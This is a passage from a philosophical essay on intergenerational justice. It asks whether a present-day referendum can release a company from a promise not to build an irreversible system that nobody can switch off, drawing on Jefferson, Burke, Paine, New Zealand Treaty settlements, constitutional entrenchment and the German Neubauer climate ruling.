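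Another, practical reason is that the dead are often bad at guessing what later people will need. *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Lechterman 2023) describes Thomas Betton, an Englishman who died in 1723 and left half the income from a perpetual trust to ransom British slaves in Turkey or Barbary. That slave market disappeared in the 1830s. Anyone faithful to the terms would have had to let the money pile up in case the market came back.

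But Lechterman does not think that the living should simply take over such gifts. He compares Betton's trust with the one Marie Robertson set up at Princeton in 1961 to educate people for government service. After her death the university began to use the money for public-service careers outside government, and her family objected. Betton's purpose had become obsolete, while Robertson's was only disputed, and she might have been right. Lechterman favours John Stuart Mill's idea that officials should review permanent trusts at intervals, amend only the obsolete ones, and keep as near as they can to the original purpose. Thirty-five years on, Larkfield's promise seems closer to Robertson's gift, because the danger remains and people disagree about how much it matters. On Lechterman's account, then, a majority's change of mind isn't enough to end the promise, even if we treat it as a legacy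 from the dead.

The other reading, that the voters would be dispossessing the unborn, usually starts from the word "usufruct". Under English common law a tenant was liable for "waste", which the jurist William Blackstone defined as spoil or destruction that harmed whoever was due to have the land next. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, published by the Constitutional Law Foundation, takes Jefferson to mean that each generation must hand on its natural estate undiminished. On this view the restraint on Larkfield comes with holding something that other people will have after you, not from a gift by the dead, and it would apply even if nobody had promised anything.

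This reading relies heavily on the word "usufruct". Jefferson also says that the earth belongs to each generation "fully, and in their own right", which a tenant could not say of a farm. His worry that someone might "eat up the usufruct" of later generations is about debts, not worn-out soil. Lechterman notes that Jefferson's famous sentence seems to contradict itself, because if the living have only a usufruct, the rest of the property could belong to someone else, possibly the dead. He suspects that Jefferson meant the word figuratively.

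A better argument for this reading relies on the comparison of generations to independent nations. France can't vote to cancel what a company owes to the citizens of Spain. If the next generation is like another nation, 81 per cent of this generation can't cancel what the company owes to the next generation's members either, regardless of who wrote the promise or whether they are still alive.

Each reading seems right about a different part of what Larkfield wants. When a legislature gives a hospital's land to a school, the next generation can give it back. A clause struck out of a licence can likewise be restored. If the voters struck out the clause and Larkfield then built nothing, later people would be as free as the voters had been, and the voters would have done no more than Jefferson allows. But later people could not undo a system that nobody can switch off. So even if the living are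 not bound by the promise just because dead people made it, they may still not be free to do what it ruled out.

Jefferson's protection for later people has a gap. He treats the debt from the Genoa loan as void, so the successors needn't pay it, and a release granted by the living could be void in the same way. Jefferson says that even the holders who had paid for old feudal privileges had bought in good faith what the seller had no right to convey, and Larkfield would be in their position. But later people couldn't stop a system that is already running, or clean a poisoned river, by declaring it void. To protect them from such harms, the living must have a duty not to cause them in the first place. That duty is premise 1, and Jefferson gives little argument for it apart from the word "usufruct".

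### Generations that overlap

Hume had already objected to the idea of a generation that dies on one day. If people came and went like silkworms and butterflies, he wrote, each new generation might choose its own government without regard to its ancestors. But in human society, people die and are born every hour.

The table below shows how this affects a vote on an old promise, using figures from Arias and colleagues and a voting age of 21.

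| Years since the promise | Voters who were adults then | Voters who were children then | Voters born since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 17% | none |
| 20 | 66% | 34% | none |
| 30 | 50% | 35% | 15% |

Nothing special happens in year 30, or in year 19 of Jefferson's society, so 19 years is a fairly arbitrary way to mark where one generation ends. The day before the deadline, nearly half of the adults are living under a decision made when they were too young to take part or not yet alive. Jefferson also lets the adults of one day run up debts that the babies of that day will help to pay. Madison's summary of his view, that a living generation can bind only itself, therefore isn't quite right.

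The argument against the referendum depends only on the line between living and future people, which is clear enough on any given day, whether or not generations have sharp boundaries. The overlap between generations even makes Larkfield's position look worse. Ten years after the promise, every voter is someone who was already alive when the company made it. Those born since are all under ten and can't vote. On these figures, it takes 51 years for people born after the promise to make up half of the voters.

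The overlap between generations is a reason to expect the living to vote with some care, though it doesn't give them authority over anyone else's claims. An American aged 25 can expect to live another 55 years, so she and her children will have to live with much of what she votes for. Independent nations seldom care that much about one another. Hume drew a conservative lesson from the gradual turnover of generations. He thought newcomers should closely follow the path their fathers had marked out, which, if it applies here at all, is an argument for leaving the promise in place.

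### Agmon's objections

Agmon argues that re-enacting the laws every 19 years would fail by its own standard, the consent of the governed. People who come of age just after a vote, for example, would live for up to 19 years under laws they had no chance to approve. Agmon calls them a lost generation. Voting every four years would help them, but the political theorist Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli predicts that even a vote every 19 years would bring instability and make long-term projects impossible. Otsuka had argued some years earlier that it probably wouldn't, because legislatures in Britain and Israel can already change basic laws by a simple majority and mostly refrain. Agmon doesn't decide between them, but thinks Muñiz-Fraticelli's prediction becomes more plausible as votes become more frequent.

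The other objection goes back to Madison's question about majorities. If authority rests on consent, a majority can bind a person only if she has consented to abide by the result, and voting doesn't show that she has. Agmon describes Mohanad, a Palestinian who became an Israeli citizen after Jewish forces conquered his city in 1948. He votes because he wants a representative who will look after his interests, which does not imply that he accepts the state's authority. People who don't vote have consented even less. Jefferson could require unanimity, but a country of millions won't reach it every 19 years.

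Other kinds of consent do not rescue the scheme either. *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (Bertram 2004) summarises Otsuka's view that living in a country could amount to real consent if people had equal resources and a good choice of other societies to move to. Agmon answers that nobody would need the votes in such a world, because residence would already count as consent. Hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they were reasonable, would also make the votes unnecessary.

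This is a bigger problem for Larkfield's referendum than for Jefferson's scheme. If 81 per cent can't bind the rest without their prior agreement, they can hardly bind people who couldn't vote. Jefferson's lost generation would get its turn to decide after 19 years, whereas under an irreversible system everyone born later is permanently lost in Agmon's sense. Otsuka's conditions wouldn't help them, since people can't leave the century they were born in, even if they may be able to leave their country.

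The critique also threatens Jefferson's starting point. Bertram wonders whether we should give up consent theory, given the lengths to which it drives Jefferson and Otsuka, and look elsewhere for the basis of authority. If we should, the dead may have some authority over the living, as Hume and Madison thought, and the living may have some over the unborn. Madison's ledger suggests that this authority might rest on benefits received, so that a government could rightly impose burdens on people who never agreed to them if those people got at least as much in return. Whatever the result of the vote, Larkfield would then have to show that later people stand to gain more from the system than they risk by it.

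## Whether a generation can renounce rights for its descendants

A century before Jefferson asked what the living may impose on their successors, James II fled and the English Parliament offered his throne to his daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange. In the *Bill of Rights*, which received royal assent in December 1689, the Lords and Commons spoke "in the Name of all the People" and submitted "themselves their Heires and Posterities for ever" to the new monarchs and their line of succession. If they had the power to do that, premise 4 of the argument against Larkfield's referendum is doubtful, because a generation that can give up its descendants' right to choose a ruler can presumably also give up their claim against a company.

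### Burke and the partnership of generations

In November 1789 Richard Price, a Dissenting minister, preached in London that the revolution of 1688 had given the people of England the right to choose their governors, dismiss them for misconduct and frame a government for themselves. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament alarmed by events in France, replied in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), reprinted in *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*. He wrote that even if the English had such a right before the revolution, they did then "renounce and abdicate it, for themselves and for all their posterity for ever".

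Hardly anyone alive in 1790 had been born when Parliament made that promise, so Burke needed a reason why it should bind them. He says society is a contract whose purposes take many generations to achieve, so the partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. The living may not end it when they please, as partners in a pepper or coffee business may. He says they are only "life-renters" of the commonwealth, who may not ruin the estate or break the entail, the legal arrangement that kept an English estate in the family by preventing its current owner from selling it.

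Burke puts limits on renunciation. He says a king may abdicate for himself but not for the monarchy, and the House of Commons can't give up its share of authority. This raises the question of how the Parliament of 1689 could give up a right that belonged to everyone who came after it. The answer that best fits the rest of the book is that Parliament was preserving an inheritance. Burke thought that hereditary succession secured English liberty, so by promising to leave the succession alone, Parliament gave away nothing that posterity had reason to want. On this reading, a generation can bind its descendants to keep an inheritance but can't dispose of it for them.

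This doesn't help Larkfield's voters, since they want to remove a protection. Burke also thought a people judges its own acts poorly, because it mistakes its own approval for a public judgment in its favour. Larkfield hopes to get more or less that kind of judgment from its 81 per cent. Burke allowed a state to depart from its settled rules in an emergency, but only out of necessity and only in the part that had gone wrong. That is an override, and it wouldn't cover a company that simply wants to proceed with its product.

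The volume's editor doubted that Burke believed his own principle. In 1776 Burke had written that at the revolution of 1688 the people "entered into their original rights", which sounds much like Price. The submission of 1689 was also less absolute than the words "for ever" suggest. The same Act released the people from their allegiance if the monarch turned Catholic, and later Parliaments altered it. A statute of 2013 removed the words that barred anyone who married a Catholic from the throne.

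### Paine's reply

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, attacked hereditary rule in *Common Sense* (1776). He argued that people may choose a king for themselves but have "no power to give away the right of posterity" by promising that his children will reign over theirs, because their children might end up ruled by a rogue or a fool. The only parallel he found for such a promise was original sin, in which all of Adam's descendants lost their free will through his choice.

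Burke's book provoked Paine's *The Rights of Man* (1791), which distinguishes two rights that Parliament claimed. The English had delegated to it the right to settle the government for themselves, and Paine accepts this. But Parliament also claimed a right to control posterity until the end of time, which nobody had delegated to it and nobody could have, because the only people entitled to do so were not yet alive to consent. Paine thought Parliament was especially hypocritical to usurp power over the unborn after expelling James II for usurping power over the living.

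He also argues from English law, under which neither a parent nor Parliament could bind a person's individual freedom past the age of 21. It would be strange, then, if Parliament could bind that person's great-grandchildren for their whole lives.

Paine also has an answer to Burke's word "renounce". If the English had the right to choose a government before 1689 because they were human beings, people born later have it for the same reason. They don't get it from their grandparents, so their grandparents can't renounce it for them. Burke would have to show that the right was inherited, which is how he preferred to think of English liberties.

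Paine is less strict than Jefferson about ordinary laws. He says an old law keeps its force because the living could repeal it and don't, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". Parliament's clauses lack even this kind of consent, since they purport to rule out repeal.

Paine argues that no obligation can exist between the dead and the unborn, because they are two "nonentities" who can never meet. Taken literally, this would also excuse Larkfield, whose present managers will never meet the people of 2190, even though under premise 1 the company owes those people something. Paine needs only the narrower point that people who will never meet have no right to command each other. He clearly thought that one generation could wrong another, or he would not have accused Parliament of usurpation.

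### Four more denials

Paine was joining an established tradition, though its members gave different reasons. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* came out at about the same time as the Bill of Rights. In section 116 Locke says that a man's promises bind him but not his children. A grown son is as free as his father was, so a father's act "can no more give away the liberty of the son" than it can give away anyone else's. Locke makes an exception for land. A father may leave his estate on condition that the son belongs to the same commonwealth, and the son may either accept the condition or decline the estate.

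In *The Social Contract* (1762), book I, chapter 4, Jean-Jacques Rousseau was answering the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought that a people could give itself to a king much as a man could sell himself into slavery. Rousseau thought that a man could not sell himself, and that even if he could, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Rousseau allowed that while they are young, a father may agree to terms in their name for their preservation and welfare, but not irrevocably or unconditionally. He concluded that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if each generation had the chance to accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary.

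The Virginia Declaration of Rights, which George Mason drafted in 1776, begins with rights of which people "cannot, by any compact, deprive or divest their posterity". It lists life, liberty, the means of acquiring property, and the pursuit of happiness and safety. It treats these rights as inherent, so each person has them at birth, whatever their ancestors signed. The delegates added a phrase limiting this to people who "enter into a state of society", to reassure slaveholders that it didn't cover the people they enslaved. Under Virginia law, the child of an enslaved woman was a slave from birth, and so was denied the liberty that, according to the Declaration, no ancestor could give away.

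In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant asks whether a church synod could swear to an unalterable creed and so bind its members, and through them the people, forever. He calls such a contract null and void, even if the highest power in the state ratifies it, because one age can't leave the next unable to extend its knowledge and correct its mistakes. He would tolerate a fixed creed for a short time, while people looked for something better. Because he objects to the permanence, his argument would apply even if everyone alive had sworn the oath gladly.

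### Paine on contracts that later assemblies can't cancel

Five years before his reply to Burke, Paine had argued, in a dispute over a bank, that some decisions do bind later governments. In 1780, when Washington's army was close to mutiny for lack of supplies, he put 500 dollars of his salary towards a private subscription. The subscription grew into a bank to supply the army, and then into the Bank of North America, which the Pennsylvania Assembly incorporated in 1782. A new Assembly repealed the charter in 1785.

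Paine, in *Dissertations on Government* (1786), said that a generation had no power to renounce rights for its descendants. He distinguished laws from "Acts of agency". The public is the only party to a law, such as a tax or a rule about theft, and may change it because the public itself enjoys or suffers the result. An act of agency is a contract, such as a loan or a sale of land, which the legislature makes on behalf of the state with another party. Because both sides had to agree to make it, neither can end it alone. If the state thinks a bank has broken its charter, it has to prove this in court like anyone else.

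Paine argues that the Assembly is only an agent, and that the party to the contract is the state, which remains "the same State" from one election to the next. When a new Assembly announces that the state is free of its obligation, it is "the Servant attempting to free his Master". If such an announcement were enough, he says, a man could free himself from a promise by breaking it.

The licence that contains Larkfield's promise looks like an act of agency, with the government on one side and the company on the other. If it is one, Larkfield can't cancel it alone. But Paine also says that the parties may change the terms by mutual consent when there is an unforeseen inconvenience. Larkfield could rely on this, because the company and the government both agree to a change, and 81 per cent of the voters have told the government that it should.

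The same pamphlet supplies an answer. Paine says representatives can't have more power than the people they represent. A government can therefore give up what Larkfield owes to the voters, because the voters could give that up themselves. It could give up what Larkfield owes to people born in a hundred years only if it were their agent too, and they have appointed no one. Larkfield could reply that the state is a single body that includes them. But Paine meant that the public of one year is the same as the public of the next, and its members do stay nearly the same over a year. Applied to a whole century, the claim starts to resemble the "political Adam" he mocked Burke for inventing, in whom all posterity is bound.

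Thomas Paine was uneasy about how long a state's contracts should last. In the *Dissertations on Government* he suggests a limit of thirty years, roughly one generation. In 1805, after a scandal over a New York bank charter, he proposed that any grant that couldn't be repealed should wait for the next legislature, so that voters could stop it at an election.

### Surrendering a liberty and releasing a debtor

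Locke, Rousseau and the rest were writing about a parent or a Parliament that puts descendants under somebody's command, which Larkfield's voters would not do. In Hohfeld's terms, the submission of 1689 tried to give later people a duty to obey, while the referendum tries to take away a claim that they have, or will have, against a third party. The old arguments therefore can't simply be applied to the referendum.

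Some arguments against giving away descendants' liberty also apply to waiving obligations owed to them. Locke argues that a father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's. The same reasoning applies to anything else that belongs to the son, so the father can't forgive a debt owed to him either. Paine's argument about consent also applies to both acts, because people who don't yet exist can't consent to losing a protection or to being ruled by a king.

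Rousseau's argument about children should also apply to claims that people may waive for themselves, such as claims against companies. He thought that nobody can give up even his own liberty, but his argument about children does not depend on this. He supposes that a man could give himself away, and denies that he could give his children away even then.

The analogy fails at Locke's exception for land. Parents often reduce what their children will inherit. A farmer who forgives a neighbour's debt leaves his daughter a smaller estate, but she can't complain that he has waived her claim, because the debt was owed to him. Suppose instead that the neighbour has buried a tank that will poison the well in forty years, when the daughter will be drinking from it. The farmer can forgive the damage to his own water but not the harm to his daughter, because that claim was never his.

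Larkfield's duty resembles both cases. The part that rests on the promise may be like the neighbour's debt, which the living could forgive, but the part that rests on the system's danger is like the tank. The Virginia list includes safety, though its drafters were worried about governments rather than physical hazards like buried tanks.

Kant's argument could count against the promise as well as the vote. A permanent ban on a line of research might stop a later age from extending its knowledge, so Larkfield would be right to complain of a promise never to build the system. But the actual promise ends when someone shows that the system is safe, so later people can still learn and revise. A system that nobody can switch off would leave them less able to correct a mistake than any creed would.

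### "Full and final" in New Zealand

Some claims are harder to classify than the farmer's, because the living inherited them from the dead and would pass them on if they did not give them up. New Zealand has been settling claims of this kind since the 1990s. In 1840 the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs, and the English text guaranteed their possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Crown then took much of the land. In the 1860s it invaded the Waikato and confiscated about 1.2 million acres. In the South Island it bought a vast area from the Ngāi Tahu tribe in 1848 for £2,000 and failed to set aside the reserves it had promised. The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission of inquiry set up in 1975, has been able to investigate grievances as far back as 1840 since 1985.

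Waikato-Tainui settled with the Crown in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1998. Each received an apology and land and money worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what it had lost, and in return gave up its historical claims. The Ngāi Tahu Claims Settlement Act 1998 declares the settlement final and prevents the courts and the Waitangi Tribunal from reopening it. The settlement covers Crown actions before 21 September 1992, including wrongs that nobody had yet researched. A girl born into the tribe in 2020 therefore can't bring a case about the Crown's 1848 purchase of Ngāi Tahu land, although she never consented to the settlement. She could still bring one about a Crown action in 2030, because the settlement doesn't end the Treaty of Waitangi.

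The Crown negotiates only with people who can show that they have a mandate. Typically the claimant group holds meetings to choose its negotiators, the Crown decides whether to recognise them, and the adult members, but not the children, vote on the finished deed, usually by post. The process was much looser for an earlier settlement, the 1992 fisheries deal, which negotiators signed after a round of meetings but without a ballot. The resulting Act ended the commercial fishing claims of all Māori, including tribes that had refused to sign. Some objectors complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which in 2000 found no breach of their rights as a minority, partly because the government had consulted widely. The committee was judging what the government owed to living dissenters, so its decision is of limited use in working out what is owed to the unborn.

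A settlement can end a claim permanently and still allow the amount paid to increase later. The Waikato and Ngāi Tahu negotiators settled early, when they couldn't know how much other tribes would get. They obtained relativity clauses, under which the Crown has to pay more if the total value of all settlements passes NZ$1 billion in 1994 dollars. The payments keep Waikato-Tainui's share at 17 per cent and Ngāi Tahu's at about 16 per cent. If the total reached $1.5 billion, for example, Waikato-Tainui's share would be $255 million, which is $85 million more than it first received. The total passed the threshold in 2012, and both tribes have since had further payments. This money went to the tribes as they were at the time of payment, including members born after the vote.

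Many Māori doubt that these settlements will last. Margaret Mutu, a Māori scholar who has negotiated for her own tribe, argues that the Crown largely dictates the terms. If so, people who accepted because they expected nothing better can hardly have given up their grandchildren's claims. Earlier settlements provide some grounds for this doubt. In the 1940s Parliament legislated for settlements with both tribes that it meant to be lasting. Ngāi Tahu's was £300,000, paid in instalments that lost value to inflation, and about fifty years later the Crown was negotiating again.

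The Crown can answer that the 1940s deals rested on thin research and weak mandates, and that it has done better this time. A deeper reply is that the claim over the 1848 purchase belongs to the tribe, which existed then and still does. The girl born in 2020 would have shared in it only as a member, and as a member she also shares in what the tribe received for it. Waikato-Tainui registered some of its returned land in the name of Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, the first Māori king, who died in 1860, partly so that later members could not easily sell it. On this view the living gave up something that was the tribe's to give, much as Locke's father could attach conditions to his land. This reply seems good to me, but it depends on the tribe having got a fair price, and a later member may reasonably think it didn't.

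Larkfield would like to be in the Crown's position, but its request differs from the Waikato settlement. The Waikato negotiators were settling a wrong the Crown had already done, and they knew roughly what it had taken. Nobody knows what Larkfield's system would do, and the people it might harm would be giving up protection against an injury to themselves. The voters in a worldwide referendum are also unlike the tribe, which had held its claim for 150 years and would go on managing the proceeds for its members. Larkfield has offered no proceeds. If it offered some, perhaps as a fund for people born later, the voters would be setting the price of other people's safety while expecting to enjoy the product themselves. A later generation that thought the price too low might find that money could no longer put things right.

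## Constitutional entrenchment and who counts as the people

The Act that made the Ngāi Tahu settlement final is an ordinary statute, so New Zealand's Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority. Larkfield's promise would be even easier to remove, because it is in an operating licence that the government can rewrite. People who want to protect later generations often ask for entrenchment, which means making a rule harder than ordinary law to change, or impossible. If Larkfield's promise had been in a constitution, the 81 per cent vote might have had no legal effect. It is less clear that entrenchment would have affected what the company owes. Anyone who argues about entrenchment also has to say who "the people" behind a constitution are, and one answer casts doubt on premise 3.

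### Degrees of entrenchment

A parliament can repeal an ordinary statute with the same majority that passed it. Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Some countries also restrict when their constitutions can be revised. Portugal's assembly must normally wait five years between revisions, though four-fifths of its members can vote to start sooner.

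An eternity clause bars any majority from amending a constitutional rule. Under article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, no amendment may affect the principles in article 1, on human dignity, or article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. But article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. Many eternity clauses in other countries don't bar their own repeal, so in theory a large enough majority could repeal the clause and then the rule it protected.

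*Whose constitution?* (Tremmel, 2019) reports a survey of 735 past and present constitutions by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found unamendable clauses in 28 per cent of them. Among constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30 per cent of these clauses concerned basic rights. More often, they protected a system of government. Luxembourg's constitution, for example, long barred any change to the Grand Duke's prerogatives during a regency. So a rule's being unamendable is little evidence that anyone has a moral claim to it.

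Defenders of entrenched clauses sometimes say that a later generation can always start a revolution. Tremmel thinks this argument is cynical. Iran's constitution makes the Islamic character of the state unalterable, and by the time he wrote, most Iranians had been born after its adoption in 1979. When millions of them protested in 2009, the state brutally suppressed the protests.

### Ulysses at the mast

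The usual defence of entrenchment compares it to a sensible person restraining himself. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard model of self-binding. In a calm moment, a people puts some choices out of its own reach because it expects panic or temptation later. The political theorist Stephen Holmes added that such restraints make people more capable. For example, a parliament that doesn't have to decide again who may vote has more time to govern.

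The political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy gives a more everyday example. A man going out drinking hands his phone to a friend and asks the friend not to let him call his ex-wife. Later, drunk, he demands the phone back and the friend refuses. Few people would say the friend had overridden his will, since he was sober when he made the first decision. In the same way, a constitution that citizens adopt after long deliberation might restrain hurried politicians without taking anything away from the citizens.

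The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that a majority binding its successors is unlike a person binding himself. A man who gives up his phone before drinking is the same man who later wants it back, and the next morning he will agree that giving it up was sensible. When the parliament of 1950 binds the parliament of 2020, the later members are different people, who may have thought just as hard and reached another view. Treating them like the drunk man assumes that the earlier parliament was right, which is what they dispute. Tremmel adds that a generation may bind itself, but its self-government shouldn't become rule over the next. Elster himself came to think that the makers of constitutions are often trying to bind other people.

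Another reason the model fits Larkfield badly is that the promise was chiefly for people other than those who made it. Ulysses has himself tied up for his own sake, so once the ship is past the Sirens he can tell the crew to untie him. Suppose instead that a man with a violent temper gives his shotgun to a neighbour to keep his family safe. If he asks for it back one calm morning, the fact that he chose to hand it over doesn't settle whether he should get it, because the arrangement wasn't only for him. Describing Larkfield's promise as humanity's self-restraint makes it sound like Ulysses' ropes, and then it seems natural that humanity may untie itself.

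### Protection that also confines

In 1997 the Supreme Court of Chile struck down the government's approval for an American company to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego. The court relied on a constitutional right to live in an environment free from contamination, and it held that the right protects future generations as well as present ones. A right in an ordinary statute would have been a weaker safeguard, since a simple majority in a later legislature could have repealed it.

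A protection of this kind also limits the people it protects. Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions "double-edged swords" for this reason. A clause that is hard to amend protects later generations from earlier ones, but it also stops them from making their own rules by simple majority. If the Chileans of 2090 need to clear part of that forest to stop a tree disease, they may have to overcome a right that their grandparents created for their benefit.

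Entrenching Larkfield's promise would limit later people too. They couldn't license the system by an ordinary majority, even if they had better reasons than today's voters, and some of them might die of diseases that it could have treated. But they could campaign to amend the clause, which, unlike the system, can be undone. Gosseries (2014), in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, argues that concern for later generations can sometimes justify rigidity even though it limits them. A rule that stops one generation from closing off an option for all the others seems a good candidate for such rigidity.

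González-Ricoy separates two worries about entrenched clauses. One is that circumstances may change until a clause no longer serves the people it was written for. The other is that, even if it still serves them, they never agreed to it and can't easily repeal it. He weighs these worries against the poor treatment that later people get from ordinary politics. Incumbents put off policies that cost money now and bring benefits after the next election, and governments and firms hesitate to cut emissions when they doubt that others will keep doing so.

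He thinks the legitimacy of a clause depends largely on how people adopt, word and amend it. General wording lets courts adapt it but gives unelected judges more power. Adopting a clause should be far more demanding than passing an ordinary law. For example, enough signatures could force parliament to call a convention of ordinary citizens drawn by lot, with some seats reserved for minorities. The country would then have a paid holiday for public deliberation, followed by a referendum with a minimum turnout. Spain fell far short of this in 2011, when parliament put a debt limit into the constitution in August, with most people on holiday, little discussion and no referendum.

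Later citizens should also be able to amend the clause through a process as demanding as the one used to adopt it. An eternity clause is very unlikely to meet this standard, though González-Ricoy allows that the stakes might sometimes be high enough to accept one anyway.

By these standards, a single worldwide vote that Larkfield itself asked for is a poor way to remove a protection. A better process, in which citizens were drawn by lot and had time to deliberate, would give the result more authority over the people who took part. González-Ricoy concedes that it can't do much more. However inclusive the process, a great many later citizens never had the chance to take part in it.

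Tremmel wants citizens to have a regular chance to revise their constitution. Jefferson thought that constitutions should lapse every 19 years, but Tremmel would keep the old text in force and appoint a reform commission every 25 years, or about once a generation. Each commission would sit for no more than a year and propose changes to individual clauses, and the existing clauses would stand if citizens rejected its proposals. He would make the commissions automatic because governments and legislatures in some American states have resisted conventions that voters approved. These states regularly ask voters whether to call a convention, and by 1970 voters had said yes 29 times out of 72, but eight of those conventions never met.

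Tremmel expects this flexibility to make constitutions last longer. He cites a study of 935 constitutions by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, which found that more adaptable ones tend to survive longer. This may be partly because stable countries find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep one. To answer the fear that later generations would amend recklessly, he points out that the constitutions of 120 countries now refer to the environment or sustainable development, and that most of these provisions are recent. Newer constitution-makers therefore seem more far-sighted than older ones, although such clauses are easier to write than to obey.

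If a commission met 25 years after Larkfield's promise and recommended loosening it, people who were children or not yet born when the promise was made would have a say in the law they live under. But the commission would still consist of living people, and would be no better placed than the referendum to speak for people born later.

### The German climate order

In *Neubauer* (March 2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide how far the living may shift burdens to later decades. The complainants, most of them young and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged the Climate Change Act of 2019, which set annual emission limits for Germany up to 2030 but did too little to regulate emissions after that.

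Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the Federal Constitutional Court took this to require that the country eventually become climate neutral. The more Germany emitted before 2030, the faster it would have to cut emissions afterwards. Nearly everything people do, from heating a flat to visiting their parents, still causes emissions, so very steep cuts would threaten nearly every kind of freedom.

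The court held that fundamental rights already protect people against this. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, quotes the press release in which the court calls these rights "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" and objects to burdens "unilaterally offloaded onto the future". The court found a violation in how the Act divided emission cuts between the years before and after 2030, and told the legislature to set out the path of the later reductions. It did not find that the state had failed to protect the complainants from climate change itself.

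The rights in question belonged to the complainants, who were alive and could expect to live through the steep cuts. The court said that people not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present. Article 20a mentions the state's responsibility to future generations, but the court treated this as an objective obligation, which is close to an undirected duty because it binds the state without giving any particular person a right to enforce it.

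So the order supports premise 1 only in part. It does count against the view that nobody can have a complaint until the loss arrives. The court didn't make the complainants wait until the 2030s to see how bad the cuts would be, because the emissions that would cause them were already happening and were irreversible. Someone could extend this reasoning to people born in 2060, but the court did not.

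Living people would have to bring a similar case against Larkfield, perhaps teenagers who expect to live with the system for sixty years. Each could withdraw her own complaint, but even if all of them did, the state's objective obligation would remain, because complainants have no power to waive it.

### One people or a series of peoples

Premise 3 is that the living are not the future people to whom Larkfield owes its duty. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's theory of democracy might be used against it. His 2023 book, *Sovereignty Across Generations*, contrasts two views of how citizens relate to a constitution they inherit. On the serial view, each generation owns the constitution in turn, as successive owners own a car, and may do what it likes with it. On the sequential view, which Ferrara defends, the constitution's author is a people that includes past, present and future generations,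 and the living are only its current segment.

Ballacci (2025) explains in *Representing the Future* that, on the sequential view, the living co-author the constitution and may amend it, but only within limits set by its essentials. Those limits protect the rights of future generations and the political project that earlier generations began. Constitutional courts guard the limits on behalf of the whole people, while legislatures mainly represent the living. In *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty*, Ferrara (2025) bases the limits on "vertical reciprocity", the idea that the living owe fair terms of cooperation to those before and after them. He thinks the essentials are unamendable even where no eternity clause protects them.

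Ferrara objects to the serial view by imagining six successive generations that each remake the constitution, for example by replacing a presidential system with a parliamentary one or two chambers with one. He says such a country no longer really has a constitution. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) accepts that these changes would be costly and might frighten off investors, but denies that they would be illegitimate. He points out that the average written constitution lasts less than 20 years, and that constitutions still outrank ordinary laws while they are in force.

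Gosseries bases the serial view on two ideas. The first is that a later decision overrides an earlier one, as when doctors follow the newer version of a patient's instructions for medical care. The second is that the views of the living count for more than those of the dead, because he thinks people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them, and today's decisions can't affect the dead. He would still have people follow inherited amendment rules, but for stability rather than out of deference to the people who wrote them.

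Ferrara's view depends on "the people" being a real collective. When a critic called this collective a fiction, Ferrara (2024), in *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, answered that a football team wins a match even though some of its players never touched the ball. Critics have also doubted reciprocity between generations. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* argues that people who don't exist can't be genuine parties to a reciprocal agreement. The living can commit themselves to later people but can't get a commitment in return.

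If Ferrara is right and humanity, or at least each nation, is one people across time, Larkfield could say that it made its promise to that people, who hold the claim, and that the voters have released the company in the people's name. But Ferrara describes populism as the attempt to raise the ordinary will of voters to the will of "the people", and Larkfield would be doing the same. If the living are only a segment of the people, 81 per cent of them are a smaller segment, and they can act for the whole only within limits that protect its later members. So premise 3 is less secure on this view, since the living are part of the claim-holder, but the argument can still rely on premise 4, which denies them authority to release the duty.

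The people as a body probably does not hold the most important claim either. Even if Larkfield made its promise to a people, its system threatens individuals, as does the buried tank that would poison the farmer's well.

If Gosseries is right, future people are outsiders to today's vote, as they are if generations resemble Jefferson's independent nations. On this serial view, the most recent decision prevails, so the voters may take back what they asked of Larkfield ten years earlier. But the serial view concerns what the dead may demand of the living, and Gosseries says the living still have duties of justice to later people. His idea about affected people also counts against the referendum, because the people an irreversible system would affect longest have no vote.

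The vote could release the whole duty only if the living and the unborn formed one people and a living majority had full authority over it. Ferrara accepts the first condition and rejects the second. Gosseries gives the living full authority, but only over their own affairs. One of Ferrara's critics proposes a middle view, that each generation may remake its institutions so long as it respects the freedom of later generations. That view would permit many amendments, but probably not a system that nobody can switch off.

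### Whether the dead can rule through officials

If generations are like separate nations, one generation may not be able to rule a later one at all. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman calls the idea incoherent, since a law applies only while the government of the day upholds it, and "only the future can enforce the law on the future". Gosseries similarly concludes that we leave rules to later generations but do not rule them, and he compares those generations with people abroad. France can punish a citizen for something he did overseas because he may return or own a house in France that the state can seize. People living in 2115 cannot return to the present to be punished. If Armenia passed a law now requiring a commemoration in 2115, and Armenians repealed it in 2114, the legislators who wrote it could do nothing.

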